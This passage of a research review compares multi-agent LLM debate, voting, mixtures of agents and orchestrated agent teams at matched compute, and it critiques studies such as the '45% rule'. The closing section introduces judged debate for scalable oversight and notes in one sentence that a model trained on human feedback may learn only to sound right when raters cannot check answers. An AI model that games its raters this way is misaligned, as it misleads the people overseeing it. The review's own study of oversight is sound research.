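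More recent models may not conform so easily. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small committees, including some made up of GPT-5.6 models, discuss 50 political and social questions. With friendly instructions, agents strongly agreed with the previous speaker in at least 70.7% of their replies, and with hostile instructions in at most 19.3%. Yet in every configuration, an agent's final choice was the same as its first in more than 90% of comparisons. Agents can therefore express a great deal of agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. However, opinion questions have no right answer for the agents to converge on, so these results do not show how the same models would behave on a mathematics problem.

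### An audit of nine studies

In *PACE*, the framework that supplied the token formula, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audits 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies to see how their results changed with the baseline. Five of the studies had compared the same systems with both a single answer and a baseline that combined several samples, for example by voting. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 its advantage disappeared against the sampled baseline.

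Only 15 of the 53 had beaten the single answer by clearly more than sampling error. The stronger baseline removed some real gains, but in many cases the original difference may have been noise.

Across the eight studies that used sampled or budget-matched baselines, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than the baselines on average, and they scored lower on average in each study. Of 474 comparisons, 35 favoured the multi-agent system by more than sampling error and 171 favoured the baseline. The average deficit was 1.2 points in the two studies that explicitly limited a resource such as thinking tokens. The ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, found a small advantage for multi-agent systems at roughly comparable compute.

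The audit's nine studies include those by Smit, Zhang, Choi and their colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the earlier evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol, so the audit is not a systematic review either. Six of the nine studies set out to test multi-agent systems sceptically, and the study by Zhang and colleagues supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Some of the systems were teams of agents that did not use debate. The figure of 53 out of 123 therefore describes these studies and does not estimate how often published gains would disappear in general.

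Results also varied widely between studies. The audit's statistical model predicts that a new study could find an average effect anywhere from −0.515 to +0.125 on the log-odds scale. For a baseline that scores 70%, that range is about 12 points worse to 3 points better, so a new study could easily find a modest gain without contradicting the audit.

The token limit on reasoning may explain some of the variation. When each chain of thought was limited to about 100 tokens, multi-agent systems scored 7.7 points higher than single agents in one group of comparisons. With 500 tokens or more, they scored 1.2 to 3.5 points lower. A single agent that runs out of tokens before finishing a problem is a weak baseline, and reading other agents' partial work might help most then.

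Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a new test that counted the tokens used in every call. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using an average of 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored slightly higher with 13,982 tokens. At equal token use, debate scored an estimated 1.5 points lower than voting, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher. This makes an advantage of more than 3.5 points for debate unlikely, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

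To test whether the content of the discussion mattered, a control condition gave the agents messages about unrelated questions, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones. The agents still scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with the real messages, a difference too small to establish with 250 questions. This fits poorly with Du and colleagues' finding that removing the reasoning from the messages lowered the MMLU score by 8 points, although they used a different model and only 100 questions.

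In theory, agents that all have the same evidence should gain little from exchanging messages, because no message can add information about the correct answer beyond what that evidence contains. Real models use evidence imperfectly, so a message can still help by working out an implication that the reader missed, but independent samples and longer reasoning also provide that kind of help. The argument does not apply when agents hold different pieces of evidence.

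Few of these tests used the strongest current models. The debate in *PACE* and the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the 23-model study used only open models. The most detailed results on commercial models come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qian included newer commercial models but did not measure accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues chose smaller models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on these benchmarks for debate to show any effect. Testing debate on the strongest models would require harder questions, a context window large enough for the whole transcript, and a comparison with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

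## Discussion between different models, or with divided evidence

Copies of one model that read the same question have the same evidence and often make the same mistakes. Discussion is more promising when agents have different information or make different mistakes, because it might then achieve something a vote cannot.

### What messages can add

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an exact form of the argument that messages add no evidence when every agent already has the same evidence. Let Y be the correct answer, S the evidence that all K agents share, and X₁ to X_K the evidence that each agent holds privately. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Agents produce a transcript from their evidence and from random choices unrelated to the answer, and processing evidence cannot create new information about Y. Therefore

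I(Y; transcript | S) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S)

where "| S" means that the reader already knows S. If the agents hold no useful private evidence, the right-hand side is zero, and an ideal reasoner who knew S would learn nothing from the transcript.

Real models reason imperfectly and can still gain from the extra computation, so we cannot predict from this result whether debate will beat a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

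When agents hold private evidence, a vote can be useless. Suppose three agents each see one coin flip and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one flip, or even two, doesn't help, so each agent can only guess. The majority will be right half the time, but if the agents share their flips, they can all be certain of the answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that discussion might help not only when models have different evidence, but also when they make different errors or have an outside check, such as a software test. Different errors also make voting more accurate, so a mixed team's results are evidence for discussion only if they beat a vote among the same models.

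An outside check helps by blocking bad changes. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time, and an exchange corrects 20% of wrong answers but spoils 10% of right ones. Accuracy then falls by 4 points. If a check lets through 90% of the good changes and only 20% of the bad ones, accuracy rises by 2 points instead:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.036 − 0.016 = 0.02

As with self-correction, a fair baseline must have access to the same check.

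### Mixture of agents

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the best positive result at roughly comparable compute. It compares voting and debate with a mixture of agents, a method from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) that arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer answer independently. Each model in the next layer combines all of those answers into a new one, and after the last layer a single model writes the final answer. Each layer receives only the previous layer's answers, so the prompts do not keep growing as they do in a long debate.

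The test used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and allowed up to about 20 times the compute of one answer. These are the best results for each method:

| Method | Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

The "5 models" were all copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The vote used the same model, so it is a suitable baseline, but the result is not evidence about mixing different models.

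Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time from a formula rather than measuring it. Under that formula and the hardware they assumed, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. Debate and mixtures involve a lot of reading, so counting total tokens instead would make them look more compute-intensive. Ten independent answers should also use only about half of the maximum budget, although the researchers report that voting had stopped improving by then. The audit in *PACE* classifies the gains from both debate and the mixture as undetermined.

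The mixture's 2.7-point lead over voting could also be due to chance. Without a question-by-question comparison, its 95% interval is about 4 points either way, and picking the best of many configurations tends to inflate a score. Wunderlich and colleagues found similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, which makes pure chance less likely. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a two-layer mixture of Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.2 points below a vote at equal token use on 250 MMLU-Pro questions (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8 points below). The two studies used different numbers of layers and different measures of cost, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

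### Teams of different models

A mixed team can do well because its members complement one another or simply because one of them is strong. The difference matters for the best-known case for mixing models, made by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, an earlier version of their paper on how rarely debate beats voting. They took four debate systems and had the software pick either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random for each reply. These are the average scores over nine benchmarks:

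| Debate system | GPT-4o mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models improved the original procedure by 6.4%, a relative gain over the average of the two uniform teams. Compared with the GPT-4o mini team alone, mixing raised the original procedure's score by 2.4 points and lowered AgentVerse's by 1.7 points. A single chain-of-thought answer from GPT-4o mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, a vote over GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 80.4%, and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0%. Using the better model alone therefore worked about as well as mixing the two. The researchers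 did not compare their mixed teams with a vote over answers from both models.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested strength against diversity more directly. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a model judge compares answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's reference answers. With the same final model combining the answers, a mixture of six different open models won 59.1% of these comparisons, while six samples from the strongest of them won 65.7%. In over 200 further experiments, both quality and diversity helped, but quality mattered more. Sampling only the strongest model requires knowing which model is strongest on the task. Even on a blend of three tasks that each suited a different model, only two mixed line-ups beat the single-model method, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

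Weak models can also lower a group's score. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, a group of three 70-billion-parameter models scored 70.1%, but only 67.5% with two 8-billion-parameter models added. When the larger model only combined answers from the smaller one, it scored 52.9%, 11 points lower than when it answered alone. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) similarly reports that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

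Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different open models and compared three rounds of debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same team. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The difference of 1.04 points had a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and a second set of questions gave a similar result.

Mixed teams corrected themselves more often, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But a vote over nine answers can also overturn a wrong majority among the first three, and the 63.7% does not count right majorities that discussion overturned. Teams' accuracy depended mainly on how strong their members were, ranging from 93.7% for teams of strong models to 75.6% for teams of weak ones. Once the researchers controlled for strength, including more model families brought no further benefit.

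Mixed teams may still be useful without discussion. In 19 combinations of team and task, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points after debating. In those cases, the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 points with a vote alone.

*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) offers more favourable evidence from debates between GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen-Plus on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Debate beat a vote over the three opening answers by 13 points on the hardest MATH problems and by 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, but lost by 4 points on GSM8K and 3 on MMLU. The debate used twelve model calls and the vote used three, so extra computation might account for the gains. At least one of the study's baselines also looks faulty. A debate among copies of GPT-4o mini scored 64.5% on GSM8K, but Zhang and colleagues got 94.9% from the same model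 with the original procedure.

Two models from different companies may also differ less in practice than they seem to. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best uniform team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, which made the agents' errors less alike but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. In Qian's two-member debates on opinion questions, mixed pairs given hostile instructions reported mild disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for identical copies, but models in both kinds of pair rarely changed their answers.

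### Evidence divided between agents

Psychologists have studied divided evidence since 1985 with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone in a group knows favour a wrong option and the facts scattered among its members favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups talked more about the facts they all knew, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

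In a task of this kind, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. Each copy saw all four criteria that favoured a decoy, but only two of the six that favoured the right candidate.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote over the five agents | 7.7% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% |

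Each agent's own evidence pointed to the decoy, so voting amplified the mistake. A vote over 30 answers scored only 1.0%, and debate scored 17 points higher with only slightly more tokens. That gap is not strong evidence that communication works, because messages about unrelated questions did at least as well as real ones. The benefit may have come mostly from disturbing the agents' confidence in the decoy. When all four peers named the decoy, an agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in a real debate and 63.0% of the time after irrelevant messages.

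The 92.5% score shows that this small model could weigh the evidence when it had all of it. The agents rarely shared enough to make that possible, and every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of questions. A test of one model with 8 billion parameters cannot show whether stronger models would share more. According to the information argument, stronger models have the most room to gain when evidence is divided.

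Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models, many of them much stronger, on 65 hidden-profile tasks in which agents did not know that others had different facts. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than most, rising from about 22% before discussion to 67.1% afterwards. A vote could hardly have produced that gain, because most agents started with a wrong answer. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing, and models that did well with all the facts were not reliably better in groups.

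Stronger models also failed mainly by not sharing facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A lighter procedure, in which agents shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason against the leading option before deciding, raised accuracy to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini. These gains may be exaggerated because the starting scores were unusually low. Gemini started at 17.3% on these tasks but averaged 55.0% over the whole benchmark. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added about 35 points for three agents and less than 1 point for seven.

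If one model can receive all the evidence, that is usually better than a discussion between models. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, the single model used 777 tokens per question and the debate used 23,604. Discussion makes more sense when the evidence is too long for one context window or when some of it must stay private.

### Choosing when to debate

Even if debate adds little on average, it might be worth using on selected questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tried to predict which ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B 300 MuSiQue questions, which require facts from several passages. They tested each model with three methods: a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two copies of the model with a moderator. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens per question.

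Choosing the best method for each question would have beaten the best single method by 14.0 points for Llama and 13.7 for Ministral. But this requires knowing the correct answers, and some of the gain is luck, since repeated runs of one method would also succeed on different questions. Debating only when all three sampled answers differed gained 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

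The counts for Llama show why the rule achieved so little:

| Three sampled answers | Wrong answers that debate corrected | Right answers that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Two the same | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| All different | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers in every group. It gained most when the samples all differed, largely because the vote was then rarely right and debate had few right answers to spoil. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, but not where it is needed. Of the 47 corrections, 31 were on questions where at least two samples agreed, which the rule would have left to the vote. (The paper's abstract describes these 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were.)

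Prompting the model to question its answers did not help to find those cases. The researchers asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong, and then asked if it would change the answer. Llama changed all 127 of its unanimous answers, including the correct ones.

The first model's confidence was a more useful guide to when debate helps in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), which had models classify how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 classifications and worsened 236. Debate produced a clear net gain when the first model was unsure, but when it was confident, 62% of the changes made the classification worse.

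Niu and Zhang used agreement between different models to decide when to skip debate. They describe the condition as two of three models agreeing, but their threshold of 0.67 is slightly above two-thirds, so the program probably required all three to agree. Answers accepted without debate were right 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On all four benchmarks, selective debate also scored higher than debating every question. The savings were smaller on harder questions. On GSM8K, 89.5% of questions skipped debate, but only 17% of the hardest MATH problems did, and token use on those problems fell by just 10%.

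## Teams of agents with roles and tools

A team of agents divides a task among its members, whereas in the discussions described so far every model worked on the same question. Each agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and reads the result before choosing the next action. In the most common design, an agent called the orchestrator breaks the task into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the subagents' reports.

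Supporters claim three advantages for this arrangement. Subagents have separate contexts, so the orchestrator can read a one-paragraph report instead of the dozens of pages behind it. They can work in parallel, which may save time or let the team search more widely. They can also specialise, with different instructions and tools for each role. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* emphasises separate contexts, because file contents and abandoned ideas pile up in a long session, slow the model's responses and raise the cost.

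Dividing work among agents has drawbacks. Agents leave things out when they report their work, and according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, important details often disappear after several handoffs. If subagents run one after another, the user also pays for a team without saving time.

### Anthropic's research system

One of the best-known cases for teams of agents is *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025) by Anthropic, which sells access to such a team. In this system, a lead agent plans a research project and delegates parts of it to subagents. On an internal evaluation, the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

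The team also used far more computation. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. But The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* reports that upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 helped more than giving Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice the token budget.

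The 90.2% gain is inconclusive under the one-sided rule for equal compute, because a single agent with four times the tokens might have done as well. Anthropic recommended teams only for valuable tasks, especially those with a lot of parallel work or more information than one context window can hold. It advised against them when agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another, and noted that most coding offers less parallel work than research. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) later reported that two models working together on coding did worse than one alone.

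### The 45% rule

The most systematic attempt to predict when teams help comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which first appeared in December 2025 and later grew to six benchmarks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
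- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some discussion between the other agents.

This gave 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. One of the nine models was no longer available for the last two benchmarks. These are the average success rates for a single agent and for a centralised team:

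| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Centralised team | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |
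| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by how easily each task divides. A financial question may require news, company filings and an assessment of operations, which three agents can research at the same time. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary.

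This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They also scored each benchmark for complexity, based partly on how teams had performed, and Finance Agent and PlanCraft still received almost equal scores, 0.407 and 0.419.

They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and other measures. Two terms produce the 45% rule. If b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average, then the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

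0.040 − 0.236b

The effect is positive when b is below 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 and negative when b is above it. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of about 45%, above which adding agents should no longer help.

The 45% threshold is much less exact than it looks. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that estimate alone within its interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The conversion to a percentage also seems slightly off, because single agents averaged about 46% across the six benchmarks, and a point above that average can't be 45%. The calculation also holds measures such as efficiency and message traffic constant, although these change when a team gains members.

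A more serious problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. Results on the same benchmark share its peculiarities, so the configurations are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. A cluster-robust correction, which treats each benchmark as a group, raises the p-value of the key interaction (−0.236) from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer significant. Kim and colleagues point out that the correction may be too strict with so few groups, but the interaction remains unconfirmed.

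The single agent's score remains significant as a separate term after the correction (p = 0.004), and Kim and colleagues cite this as confirmation of the rule. But its coefficient is positive, which means that configurations in general did better on tasks where a single agent did well. That would be true whether or not teams helped. Another term that remains significant (p = 0.030) is more relevant because it links higher single-agent scores with a larger penalty for team designs that let errors spread. This gives some support for diminishing returns, but not for a threshold at 45%.

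The averages in the table also fit the rule only loosely. Single agents scored below 45% on three benchmarks, and centralised teams made a substantial gain on just one. On Workbench, where the rule predicts a loss, decentralised teams scored 66.4%, 3.5 points more than a single agent.

The threshold did better on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Three newer models also fitted the general pattern on BrowseComp-Plus. The best team beat a single agent by 14 points for both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, whose single agents scored 36% and 34%, but by only 3 points for GPT-5.2, whose single agent scored 45%. Picking the best of four teams inflates all these gains. For all three models, the equation favoured the hybrid team, which was never the best.

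In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which is a fair summary of what the data can support.

Centralised teams must also have used about three times as many tokens in total as single agents, since they achieved about a third as many successes per token with almost the same average success rate. Kim and colleagues report that all systems averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the teams took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. The larger total makes the teams' losses more convincing, but it leaves open whether a single agent could have matched their gain on Finance Agent with the same number of tokens.

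### A test in customer service

All six of those benchmarks give an agent a task and leave it to work alone. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on τ²-bench, where an agent must follow a written policy while talking with and helping a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Success depends mainly on whether the company's database or the customer's device ends up in the right state.

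Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model. In the team, an orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent had sole access to the company's tools, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The comparison covered six models from three families in about 7,950 conversations, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer.

The team was limited to four times the 75th percentile of the number of tokens the single agent generated per conversation, counting the team's hidden reasoning and messages between agents. The single agent had no limit, but none of its conversations would have reached the team's limit.

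The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which covers 12 combinations from four of the models, the team did worse by a weighted average of 28 points (95% interval 12 to 44). About three-quarters of that loss occurred in conversations where the team ran out of tokens.

The 45% rule predicts a gain for the team only where a single agent scores below 45%. The single agent was clearly below 45% in two combinations and close to it in a third. For these three, Yang and Shi also tested the team without its token limit, and a single agent that had the limit but followed the team's routine of planning each step and then reviewing the plan.

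| Model and domain | One agent | One agent, planning and reviewing | Team | Team without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone company | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 nano, telephone company | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.0% |

In the two combinations where the rule predicts a gain, the team scored 22 and 13 points below the single agent. Without the limit, the team matched the single agent in one combination, though it typically generated 5.5 times as many tokens, and was still 10 points behind in the other. The airline result was a tie under every arrangement. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the team gained 10 points in the airline domain (interval 1 to 19), but this was the only clear gain among many comparisons.

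The single agent that planned and reviewed did not differ detectably from the ordinary one in any of the three combinations, and it beat the team in both telephone-company combinations. Following the team's routine in a single context therefore avoided most of the loss in performance. The comparison also separates the effect of the extra steps from the effect of dividing the work, but imperfectly, because the team's orchestrator lacked some information that the single agent had.

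Because of that missing information, the study failed a validity condition. Yang and Shi had required in advance that the database agent carry out at least 90% of the orchestrator's orders to change data exactly as issued, but it did so for only 25%. The orchestrator had never seen the tool definitions, so 13% of its orders named a tool that did not exist and 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs. The database agent corrected these orders, but it refused or diverted another 41%.

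The plan called for fixing such a fault and rerunning the experiment. Yang and Shi wrote a fix, which raised the share to 72% in a trial with only 18 orders, but they did not rerun the main experiment. The 28-point loss is therefore good evidence against the team they built, but weaker evidence against a team whose orchestrator is told what its subagents can do. A competent designer would probably take that basic precaution.

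### Why the trend remains unresolved

The 45% rule also implies that a team helps less as the single agent improves. This is hard to test because the team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent scores high by luck, the team's measured gain falls, even if the true gain is unrelated to the single agent's ability.

Yang and Shi work out the size of this effect. Let β be the true change in the team's gain for each extra point of single-agent ability, and λ the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences in ability and not sampling error. The slope a researcher would find is, on average,

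λβ − (1 − λ)

If there is no real trend (β = 0) but sampling error accounts for a fifth of the variation (λ = 0.8), the data will show a slope of −0.2. Someone could easily mistake that slope for evidence that better agents benefit less from teams. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on the other two domains, so luck in one domain could not affect both sides of the comparison.

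Measured this way, the slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline, no trend or a rise. Results varied between combinations far more than sampling error would explain. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, lost 25 points with the airline and 81 with the telephone company. With only 12 combinations, differences this large hide any trend.

They also simulated the original check, in which the rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations. Each combination used only 20 tasks, so sampling error was large. If the gain really fell by 0.3 points for each extra point of ability, the rule would be right about 74% of the time on average in a check of that size, compared with 60% if there were no trend. It would reach 15 out of 16 in only 4% of simulated studies with the trend and 1% without it. The original score was surprisingly high in either case, and another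 check of the same size would probably score lower.

### Separate contexts at equal thinking tokens

Customer service may be a poor setting for a team because the customer reveals information gradually, so the orchestrator can't divide the task in advance. Questions that combine facts from several documents should suit a team better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two Gemini 2.5 models on such questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue.

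A single agent and each of five teams had the same budget of thinking tokens. In the main team design, a planner split the question into steps, agents completed them in order, and another agent wrote the answer. Of the other four teams, one divided the question into parallel parts, one assigned roles such as fact extractor and sceptic, one debated, and one had a judge choose among independent answers.

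A single agent was the best system, or not clearly worse than the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% and a single agent 29.0%, averaged over all models and both benchmarks. At 500 tokens, debate scored 38.0% and a single agent 39.0%.

The definition of "not clearly worse" is lenient. Tran and Kiela counted systems as tied if their 95% intervals overlapped, but two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. With 500 tokens on FRAMES, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in the main team. But Gemini's budget setting was unreliable. A single agent's visible reasoning stopped growing well short of the requested budget, while a team produced more reasoning over several calls. Part of the teams' advantage with Gemini may therefore come from more reasoning.

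Tran and Kiela also use the information argument described earlier to explain when separate contexts could help. Messages can't add to the evidence in the full context, so a perfect reasoner would do at least as well by reading that context itself. But real models overlook facts in long or cluttered text, so the part of the context that a single agent effectively uses may contain less information about the answer than a team's messages do. For example, a subagent that reads one document carefully might report a fact that a single agent would miss among fifty. Teams should therefore become competitive as the context gets longer or noisier.

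This is a good reason to expect separate contexts to help, and it agrees with Anthropic's advice to use teams when the information exceeds one context window. It also implies that separate contexts will help less if models get better at using long contexts.

### Automatic and expert designs

The teams described so far had fixed designs, which may not have suited every task. Several methods try to fix this by having software design the team. In some, a model writes candidate designs as code, tests them on sample problems and refines the best. Others train an orchestrator to choose subagents for each question. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such methods with a vote over five chains of thought. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, software bugs, web research and the mathematics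 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

The vote usually did better than the automatically designed teams, which cost up to ten times as much. GPT-5 with a vote also beat the most sophisticated teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half as many tokens. The cost figures include the search for a design, so reusing a design many times could make the teams cheaper, but it wouldn't make them more accurate.

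Clear gains appeared only on the mathematics questions, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a complex team needs capable members. This is compatible with the 45% rule, because that rule concerns a single agent's score on the task, and even strong models scored poorly on this exam. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21% on the whole exam.

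The researchers found that different roles in the automatic designs often did the same work. Many of the teams were in effect ordinary voting that cost more to run. The designs also changed little from task to task, although they were generated automatically so that they would adapt to each task.

To check whether the choice of tasks explained these results, Jwalapuram and colleagues created a task that should suit a team. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The solver must find when each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, and then which investor could have done so first or last. The calculations for different investors are independent, and most of the price data is irrelevant to any one of them. The vote still beat the automatic teams on this task.

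The researchers designed a team that did better than the vote with every model shown except GPT-4o. One agent turns the problem into a structured plan, another finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. An ordinary program runs these steps for all the investors at once and makes the final comparison. This is direct evidence that a well-designed team can beat a vote on a suitable task.

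The design combines separate contexts, parallel work and specialised roles, so the result does not show which of them was responsible. The program may also have contributed, since with it a model does not have to coordinate the work or compare the results. A single agent that followed the same plan with the same program would have been a more informative baseline.

Specialised roles have the weakest direct support of the three advantages. In the customer-service test, the team had a policy advisor and a separate database agent, which should have prevented improper changes to the database. The team made such changes in 43 of its 1,950 conversations and the single agent did so in 55 of its own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single agent following a similar routine did at least as well as the team. The orchestrator in that test lacked information, so a better-designed team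 of specialists might still do better.

The evidence that teams help is stronger for parallel work, and most of it comes from Finance Agent. All four kinds of team outperformed the single agent there, by 57% to 81% in relative terms. The independent team, whose members never communicated and had no orchestrator, gained the least. Just having several agents work separately and joining their outputs therefore achieved about 70% of the centralised team's gain. Kim and colleagues did not test whether one agent given the same total number of tokens would have gained as much.

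Whether parallel work also saves time depends on how much the agents must coordinate. Kim and colleagues report that delay grew substantially with the number of agents, often without a matching gain in performance.

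## Debate before a judge who cannot see the source text

Judged debate aims to improve the verdict of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, whereas the techniques described so far aim to improve the models' own answers. The debaters may know the right answer from the start, and the experimenter measures how often the judge picks it after reading their arguments. The purpose is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a model may learn only to sound right if the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

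### The 2018 proposal

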